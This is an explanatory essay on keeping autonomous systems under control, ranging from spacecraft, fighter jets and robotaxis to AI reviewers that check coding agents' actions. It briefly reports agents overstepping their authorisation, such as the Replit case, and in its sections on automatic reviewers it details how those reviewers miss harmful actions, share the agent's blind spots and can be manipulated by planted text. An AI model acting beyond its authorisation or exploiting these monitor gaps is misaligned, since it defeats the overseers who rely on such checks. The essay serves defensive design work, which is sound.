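Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before they send out an autonomous system that nobody will be able to correct for some time. The directive would set out what the system may do during that period and who is responsible for it. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, in case they later become unable to decide.

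It would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records that investigators will need afterwards. Devitt wants commanders to plan for inaction too. For example, they would decide whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position.

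Much of the benefit would come from rehearsal. People lose track of systems that act too fast and stop paying attention to ones that do almost nothing for weeks. Devitt proposes that commanders watch simulations of both at a human pace. A 2-second clash between cyber-defence systems, slowed down 600 times, would last 20 minutes, long enough for a commander and her lawyers to examine each decision. A 30-day underwater patrol, speeded up 1,000 times, would take about 43 minutes. Commanders could then repeat the exercise with faulty sensors or delayed messages, and revise the directive if they dislike the result.

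Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence shows that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover the possible combinations of illness and treatment. Conditions on a battlefield change at least as quickly, and the enemy is trying to make the plan fail.

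Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for, and that a machine won't change its mind or depart from what they have authorised. The first point is sound, but the Replit case shows that the second is too optimistic for agents built on language models. A directive for such an agent would need limits enforced by something other than the model.

The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to herself, while a commander mostly accepts them for other people. Devitt answers that commanders take a risk too, since they may bear legal responsibility and suffer lasting moral distress if the system does harm. That gives them a reason to be careful, but the people the system could harm still have no say.

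Medicine offers a good test of whether a signature reflects a real decision. An advance care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had discussed it repeatedly with experts. By the same standard, a commander who signs after a single briefing, or after seeing only selective information, has not really made the decision.

### Landing on Mars

People have to make all their decisions about a Mars landing before it begins. In February 2021 the Perseverance rover took about 7 minutes to descend from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, but its radio signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time engineers could learn that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for about 4 minutes. A command sent in reply would have arrived more than 11 minutes after that.

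The engineers had picked the crater, mapped its hazards from orbit and set the conditions for opening the parachute, but still left some choices to the spacecraft. During the descent, it compared pictures from its camera with the stored map to work out where it was, then steered towards the safest spot it could reach. People had chosen the map and the rule for picking a spot, but the spacecraft picked the exact spot using information that only it had at the time.

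The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016. After its parachute opened, the lander rotated faster than its designers had expected, and a sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The onboard computer used this reading to calculate the lander's height and got a result below the surface of Mars. It then released the parachute while the lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up.

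### Situations nobody listed

The main objection to prior control is that nobody can list every situation in advance. The designers of the Schiaparelli Mars lander had years to prepare for a descent of a few minutes, with no bystanders and no opponent, and they still missed something. The list soon becomes unmanageable because each feature that may be present or absent, such as rain or a pedestrian, doubles the number of combinations. Ten features give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

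One way to shorten the list is to simplify the environment. A fence that keeps people out removes every situation that involves them, which is why the ICRC wants autonomous weapons kept away from civilians. If people can eliminate 10 of the 20 features, the million combinations drop to 1,024. The software equivalent is a test environment with no route to live data.

Narrowing the agent's mission helps because a feature of the situation matters only if it affects something the agent may do. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete anything from it, however confusing the situation. It could still leak data, so its owner would also have to restrict where it can send messages.

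People can also give the agent authority for a shorter time, so the situation has less time to change. If there is a 5% chance each hour that something invalidates the original decision, the chance that the decision is out of date rises to about 40% after 10 hours and 71% after 24. For a fast-moving target, even the 20 minutes in Just Security's example of the scattering tanks may be too long. Renewing authority every hour would keep the decision up to date only if someone can be reached and looks at the situation again before each renewal.

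Instead of listing every dangerous situation, people can list the acceptable ones and have the agent stop in all others. However, the agent may not recognise that a situation is not on the list. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The Patriot system in Kuwait made a similar mistake when a friendly aircraft matched its criteria for a missile. Limits that depend on a clock, a counter or a locked door are more reliable because they work even when the agent has misunderstood its surroundings. Examples include the owner's £3,000 cap and the ICRC's limits on duration and the number of attacks.

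Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that decisions made earlier can't replace control while a weapon is in use, and that armed forces may have to run autonomous systems at human speed. It cites a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which calls for a combination of controls. The argument is strong where slowing down is possible, since a supervisor may notice something that the planners missed. But nobody can slow a spacecraft's fall to allow for radio delay, and a defence against incoming rockets that waited for a person would respond too late.

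Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. If a car drives itself only on dry motorways in daylight, its owner must still drive in snow and at night. The people who run an agent therefore have a lasting reason to widen its limits, especially after a long period without accidents. For the car, that record is good evidence of safety on dry motorways in daylight, but an assurance case for driving in snow needs almost entirely new evidence.

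## Can a machine do the stopping?

A bank can enforce a £3,000 cap by refusing any payment that would exceed it. Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground is harder, because pulling up only works if it starts early enough. An automatic off switch for a moving system therefore has to predict trouble and act while recovery is still possible.

Engineers call this technique runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain in detail. It uses two controllers. The primary controller does the actual job, and may be a neural network, a person, or software too complicated to verify. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking or climbing. A monitor and a switch connect them to the machine, and repeat these steps many times while it runs:

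1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what state the machine would be in a moment later if the action went ahead.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from that state.
4. If it could, the switch lets the proposed action through. If not, the backup controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching rule as an equation. In words:

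*if the predicted next state is recoverable, use the primary controller's action; otherwise, use the backup controller's action*

"Recoverable" is a stricter test than "within the limits". Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor has to act before the car reaches that state.

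If the machine starts in a recoverable state, the rule keeps it in one, because the switch allows only actions that lead to another recoverable state and the backup controller can always supply such an action. This holds however badly the primary controller behaves, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof. They still have to verify the monitor, the switch and usually the backup controller, which is why advocates of Simplex keep those parts simple.

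Engineers can calculate the recoverable states beforehand, or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. Calculating beforehand makes each check fast, but for complicated machines it is often so difficult that engineers settle for an overcautious boundary. Simulation works better for complicated machines, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future. It may also take too long on a small onboard computer, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

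The switch also needs a rule for handing control back to the primary controller. If it hands control back as soon as the danger passes, the machine may keep switching between controllers. Some designs therefore keep the backup controller in charge until a set condition holds or a person resets the system. Others avoid an abrupt switch by choosing the safe action closest to the one the primary controller proposed, so a car might brake gently at first.

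### Braking before a wall

Suppose software is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)*

With no delay, the car needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres to stop. A human supervisor who takes 3 seconds to respond adds 60 metres, for a total of 100. An automatic brake with a 0.1-second delay adds 2 metres, for a total of 42.

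The automatic brake can therefore leave the driving software alone until the wall is 42 metres away. The supervisor has to start responding at 100 metres, when the software still has almost 3 seconds to brake by itself. If she waits to see whether it will, she will be too late. Because the automatic brake responds faster, it can intervene less often.

These distances depend on the brakes working as expected. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 82 metres to stop. If the automatic brake still acts at 42 metres, the car will hit the wall at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). Designers could set the brake to act at 82 metres in all weather, but on a dry road it would then often act when the software was about to brake anyway.

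### Pulling up a fighter aircraft

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot has primary control, while the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

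In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover but could not fly the aircraft for him. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

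By 2023, according to Hobbs and Li, the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, gives the same figures on its *Auto GCAS* page. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are better evidence than the 98%, which is a claim about what the system can do, made by a laboratory that helped develop it.

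Counting saves requires judgement, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time anyway. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Putting collisions last makes sense even for a collision-avoidance system, because the system protects nobody if pilots turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do that.

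To find out when a pull-up counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so a system that acts later should not get in the way. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off.

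Letting the primary controller switch off its own monitor makes sense when the controller is a trained pilot. If the controller is an AI agent, only a person should be able to switch the monitor off.

### Pausing a market

Stock exchanges have automatic off switches too. Some suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, an example McDermid gives in the University of York article. In the United States, a circuit breaker can also halt the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply near the end of the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

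A circuit breaker halts trading in response to prices alone, so it can act without anyone knowing why they are falling. It can't distinguish a faulty program from bad news that justifies the fall, but the halt gives people time to find out which it is. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which would speed up the fall.

Pre-trade limits apply to single orders. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's system rejects it if it is unusually large, is priced far from the market, or would take the firm over its credit limit. At Knight Capital, no automatic control enforced the runaway account's $2 million limit. Such a control would probably have stopped the trading within seconds.

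Markets need both circuit breakers and limits on each firm's orders. If thousands of firms sell at once, the market can collapse even though every order is within its firm's limits, and only a circuit breaker will respond. A faulty program can bankrupt its firm while moving the index far less than the 7% that triggers a circuit breaker.

### Automatic reviewers for software agents

A monitor in a car can calculate stopping distances from the laws of motion, but no formula can determine whether a programming agent's next command is acceptable. Deleting a folder may be what the user asked for, or it may destroy a colleague's work. Developers therefore use fixed rules for the clear cases and an AI reviewer to judge the rest in place of the user.

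According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode applies the user's "deny" and "ask" rules first. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can normally check and undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the AI reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

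The review has two stages. A quick first check is designed to err towards flagging actions, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flagged. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the first check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user for input, or ends the run if nobody is there.

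OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a second agent decides whether it may act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and asked the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have asked about all 720.

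The developers' published error rates vary with the test.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026, real actions by Anthropic's staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, March 2026, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Codex, April 2026, invented cases of an agent overstepping and real actions users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
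| Claude Code, August 2026, dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |

The 17% figure is the most realistic one for harmful actions, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Developers also keep changing the reviewers. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's reviewer with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

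The reviewers do much better than people who click through requests. In the study where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

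The comparison might look different with careful human reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless actions, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are for harmful actions.

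A monitor that caught every harmful action would add only one true alarm and still raise the 1,000 false ones. Reducing the false alarms helps more. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic reported, there would be about 400 false alarms, and one alarm in 45 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If a person spends a minute on each, they will need about 17 hours to find 9 harmful actions, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the end, as people did in the studies of approval fatigue. If the agent simply tries another method, a false alarm takes only a few seconds of computing. This is a good reason to send blocked actions back to the agent first and involve a person only when it gets stuck.

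A fighter pilot can't dismiss false alarms so easily. If a collision-avoidance system checked the aircraft's path ten times a second and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it would take over the controls needlessly three or four times an hour.

### When nobody has stated the limit

An independent test found much higher error rates than the developers had. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each task, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of forbidden actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

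Most of these errors occurred because the agent had not been shown the rule it broke. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 forbidden actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

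Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. The reviewers had approved between 67% and 92% of those 132 actions; with the rules included, they approved between 8% and 26%. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the rules included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Telling the agents the limits therefore worked better than having a reviewer catch their mistakes.

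The test probably exaggerates the problem, because its tasks are ambiguous on purpose. It also makes the remedy look easier than it is, because the researchers took the missing rules from the answer key, whereas a real user may not think of a rule until an agent is about to break it. But the problem is real. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, its reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

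Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company did not solve this. It made almost no difference for Qwen Code and slightly increased Codex's errors. Claude Code's reviewer went from 10 misses in 24 to 1, but the stronger model had refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the program treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23. A monitor that blocks nearly everything will have a low miss rate, so the miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

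Codex's reviewer sometimes approves actions that a clear rule forbids. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the rules were stated, it rated 30 of the forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of those 30. It usually reasoned that the effects would be small or reversible.

### Faulty sensors and shared blind spots

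A monitor can have faulty data as well as faulty rules. If an F-16's navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS could mistake up for down, roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible, and does not start a recovery if a component it depends on has failed. The software that pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down had no such protection against a faulty sensor.

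When a pilot is flying the aircraft, a monitor can reasonably do nothing if a sensor fails. If the primary controller is an AI agent running unattended, switching off the monitor leaves nobody in charge. The designers have to decide whether the agent should continue or stop when the monitor fails. Stopping is usually better for software, as long as a pause does little damage.

A monitor is also less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Auto GCAS has little in common with the pilot it protects, and its terrain map still works when the pilot is unconscious. An AI reviewer is much more like the agent it reviews, and in Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model for both. A request that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer in the same way. If a reviewer that normally catches 90% of harmful actions shared the agent's misunderstanding in half of all cases,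 it would catch only 45%.

People do not necessarily catch the dangerous commands that an automatic reviewer misses. In Anthropic's study, the automatic reviewer missed 116 of these commands. The human testers caught only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. The commands the machine missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

One remedy is to give the monitor different information from the agent, but the monitor may then lack facts it needs. Anthropic hides the results of the agent's commands from its monitor, partly because a web page or file might contain text written to manipulate the monitor. But if a command identifies a job only by number, the monitor can't tell whose job it is. Yang and colleagues tested nine models as monitors with the rules stated, and found that showing them command results reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%.

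A fixed rule, such as a spending cap, does not have this weakness because it cannot be persuaded. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review should not be treated as a guarantee of security, and that they do not expect this kind of system to provide one. An AI reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for a limit that the bank or the database can enforce, and is most useful for decisions that no fixed rule can settle.

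### When stopping does the damage

Some actions are more dangerous to interrupt than to continue. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during a landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is very close. Engineers call such conditions interlocks, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor to detect them.

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also do harm. If an agent is moving £500 between two accounts and a monitor stops it after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money is missing from both. Databases avoid this by grouping related steps into a transaction, so either all take effect or none do. An agent that works across several companies' systems usually has no such protection, because no single database controls every step. Its monitor should check the whole sequence before the first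 step, when refusing is still harmless.

Two monitors can also require different manoeuvres. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. One experimental system handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

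The approach also depends on having a safe state to switch to. A car or a hovering drone can usually come to rest. An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller may fly it in circles, which is safe only until the fuel runs low.

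## What should an agent do when it loses contact?

An agent that can no longer exchange messages with its operator is in a state called lost link. Nobody can tell it what to do next, so people have to choose its response before it sets off. The right choice depends on where the agent is and what it is doing when the link fails, which designers can't know in advance.

Switching off is safe if the agent does no harm while inactive. A robot lawnmower can stop its blades and wait for someone to come, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and wait. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a $4.5 million American Predator drone over Iraq lost all communications after an electrical failure. It began its flight-termination routine and shut down its engine, which put it into a spin, and it was destroyed in the crash. Designers may still prefer a crash in an empty area to an aircraft that flies on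 towards a town.

An agent that can't safely switch off has to keep working until it reaches a minimum-risk state, which companies that build automated cars call a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the industry's definition is weaker than the name suggests, because it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops on a railway crossing could meet that definition and still be in great danger.

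### Five possible responses

Designers can have the agent stop, hold its position, return, continue its approved task, or continue with reversible actions only.

Stopping requires the least of an agent that may be damaged. Holding position suits short interruptions, because the operator can resume where she left off, but a hovering drone drains its battery and a ship may drift. Returning usually brings the agent back within range, but it requires enough fuel, a clear route and working navigation, and an agent that has lost its link may have lost its navigation too.

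If an agent continues its task, other people know what to expect. Air traffic controllers, for example, know where a drone is going if it follows its flight plan. Continuing can also be the only option once an action is half complete, but then the agent has to do everything the operator was doing. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, describes a Reaper drone that lost its signal to the ground during take-off in 2021. Its software could continue a take-off without the pilot, but the aircraft tended to turn left, which the pilot had been correcting. With nobody correcting it, the drone ran off the runway and crashed.

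Limiting the agent to reversible actions works best for software. An office agent can keep reading files and drafting emails without sending them. An aircraft has fewer reversible actions, since it can't get back the fuel it burns while it waits.

It is unclear which response is safest for other aircraft. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired air traffic controllers manage a busy simulated sector in southern California that contained one drone. After losing its link, the drone turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or continued on its planned route. None of these responses made a statistically significant difference to safety or to the controllers' workload. Aircraft came too close to each other an average of 0.46 to 0.83 times per run, depending on the condition, but with only 12 controllers, the test could easily have missed a real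 difference. The drone also followed its procedure every time.

The table shows common responses for five kinds of agent. McDermid gives the durations for cars and ships in the University of York article. The other durations are rough because they vary with the design.

| Agent | Common response | Minimum-risk state | How long it must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Slow down and pull over | Parked out of traffic | Tens of seconds |
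| Ship | Continue to port, or hold position | In port, or waiting for a rescue crew | Perhaps several days |
| Drone | Hover or circle, then return | On the ground at a known site | Minutes to hours, depending on fuel |
| Spacecraft | Enter safe mode | Powered, warm and able to hear Earth | Days or weeks |
| Software agent | Finish or undo the current step, then stop or take only reversible actions | No half-finished changes | Usually seconds or minutes |

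### A lost-link procedure, step by step

GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, described the usual procedure for drones in 2012. The drone hovers or circles for a set time while it tries to reconnect, and then returns to its launch site or ends its flight where it is. A complete procedure might work like this for a small drone inspecting a bridge:

1. A timer restarts whenever a valid message arrives from the operator. If it reaches 10 seconds, the drone treats the link as lost. A shorter limit would interrupt the inspection at every brief dropout.
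2. The drone stops inspecting and hovers. It tries its backup radio, and may climb to get a clearer path for the signal.
3. If it can't reconnect within a few minutes, it flies home along a stored route, at a height that clears the bridge and nearby buildings.
4. If the link returns, the drone reports its position, its remaining battery and what it did while out of contact. It discards old commands that were waiting for delivery, and resumes the inspection only when the operator tells it to.

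The time it can spend hovering in step 2 depends on the battery:

*longest wait = battery time left − time to fly home − reserve*

Suppose the drone has 16 minutes of battery left, is 6 kilometres from home and flies at 10 metres per second. The trip takes 10 minutes, so with a 2-minute reserve it can wait 4 minutes before heading home. A headwind of 4 metres per second would stretch the trip to almost 17 minutes, and the drone couldn't get home even if it left at once. It therefore needs a closer backup landing site.

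The stored plan can also go out of date. If a drone climbs on an air traffic controller's instructions and its operator forgets to update the lost-link plan, the drone may descend to its old altitude when the link fails, possibly into another aircraft's path. According to GAO, each approved drone operation in the United States had its own lost-link procedure in 2012, so controllers had to look up what a particular drone would do.

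### The helicopter that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from a base in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reports that it flew northwest. It travelled 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city.

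According to DefenceTalk, the head of the joint American and Canadian air defence command said the choice was between shooting the helicopter down and letting it run out of fuel, hopefully over a farmer's field. The command was about to send up fighter jets when, after 20 minutes, the operators regained control by switching to another ground control station.

The Navy blamed a software fault that let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and caused it to abandon the routine. The Navy's quoted statements do not confirm this more specific explanation.

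If so, the helicopter had a suitable plan, and the fault lay in the switch from normal flight to that plan. Links often flicker before they fail, so engineers have to test what happens when a command arrives late, incomplete, or halfway through the switch. Once a fallback has begun, a single stray message should not be able to cancel it. Before cancelling the fallback, the drone should exchange messages with the operator to confirm that the link works in both directions.

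The crew also benefited from two precautions that did not depend on the failed routine. The helicopter broadcast a code telling air traffic controllers that it had lost contact, and a second control station was available. The Register also mentions a Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its lost-link procedure, which an American fighter shot down before it could cross the border.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

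A fallback can also injure someone while working as programmed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi still had a working link to its remote staff, but it tried to reach its minimum-risk state without waiting for them.

Koopman reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times run from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

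| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 seconds | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Its software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
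| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet if her body had not made the wheel slip. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car moved again. The car's software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on the type of collision, and it misclassified this one as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which might have been sensible after a side impact but was disastrous with a person underneath.

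The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody a chance to correct the mistake. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff and stay still until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved again so soon. Stranded cars are a real problem, as Waymo's power cut showed, but waiting half a minute after a collision would do little to worsen it. If the link is down, the same reasoning favours staying still until someone reaches the car.

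Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said a vehicle running the updated version would have remained stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A test programme of a few million miles could easily miss a fault that rare.

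### Safe mode, and when to suspend it

Spacecraft enter a fallback called safe mode after a serious fault. The spacecraft switches off its instruments and other non-essential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its components warm and listens for instructions from Earth. A probe coasting through empty space can usually wait like this for weeks without hitting anything.

Many spacecraft also have a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, often after several days, the onboard computer responds as if its receiver might be broken and tries a backup radio or antenna. Perseverance's computer followed similar logic when its main radio fell silent, though it was checking its own radio rather than waiting for a command.

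Waiting is dangerous when a spacecraft has only one chance to do something. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Messages took about four and a half hours each way, and its team needed until 7 July to resume the planned observations. If the probe had paused for three days during the flyby, the team would have missed most of what they had sent it to see, because it couldn't turn round. For the flyby, the engineers programmed the probe to handle any fault as best it could and rejoin its schedule without waiting for help.

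Going into orbit leaves even less room for error, because a spacecraft that doesn't slow down enough flies past the planet. When NASA's Juno probe reached Jupiter in July 2016, its main engine had to fire for 35 minutes, and its signals took 48 minutes to reach Earth. If safe mode had shut down the engine partway through, nobody on Earth would have known in time to restart it. Engineers therefore suspend the usual safe-mode response during such manoeuvres. If something fails, the computer switches to backup equipment where possible and keeps firing the engine.

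A suspension leaves the spacecraft less protected against faults that do require a pause, so the suspension should last only as long as the manoeuvre and end automatically. A software agent needs a similar exception, with the same kind of time limit, for changes it can't safely leave half-finished.

### Check-in signals and expiring permissions

A regular check-in signal, which programmers call a heartbeat, lets a software agent detect that it has lost contact. The operator's computer sends a short message every few seconds, and a separate program halts the agent if the messages stop. Trains have long used the same principle, with a handle or pedal that applies the brakes if the driver releases it.

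Suppose the signal comes every 10 seconds and the agent stops after three missed signals in a row. If the network loses one signal in 100 at random, three in a row will go missing about once in a million signals, so the agent will stop needlessly about once every four months. Stopping after two missed signals would cut the delay by 10 seconds but cause a false alarm roughly every 28 hours. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so false alarms would be more common in both cases.

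An automatic signal from a computer shows that the computer is running, but its owner may be asleep. To show that someone is supervising, a check-in has to require something only an attentive person would do, such as confirming a summary of the agent's recent changes. If check-ins are too frequent, people will confirm the summaries without reading them, as they do with permission requests.

An operator can give an agent a credential that expires after, say, 15 minutes unless the operator renews it. Once it expires, a service such as a bank or database refuses the agent's requests. This works even if the agent doesn't notice that it has lost contact, its software has crashed, or an attacker has taken it over. A permanent password keeps working until someone notices the problem and gets a message through to cancel it.

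These permissions have three weak points. An agent that loses contact just after a renewal keeps its access for almost the full 15 minutes, about 100 times as long as the deletion at PocketOS took. A permission may also expire in the middle of a job, such as a bank transfer. The agent should check that it has enough time before starting, or keep a narrow permission that lets it only finish or undo that one transfer. Finally, a permission that the agent or an unattended program can renew will never expire, even after the agent loses contact with its operator.

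### Restricting an agent by degrees

The methods so far mostly treat contact as either present or lost. Sahoo proposes a graded response for military agents. He scores each agent between 0 and 1 for how well people control it, based on six measures: whether the agent interprets instructions correctly, responds to corrections, agrees with its operator about the situation, has any of its irreversibility budget left, has checked in recently, and belongs to a group whose members still respond. The score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one measure can't offset a bad one on another.

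| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent check-ins and tests of its responses |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself and hold position, with approval for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a set routine, such as returning to base or powering down |

Sahoo calculates the check-in measure from the time since the last successful check-in:

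*check-in score = 1 − time since last check-in ÷ longest time allowed*

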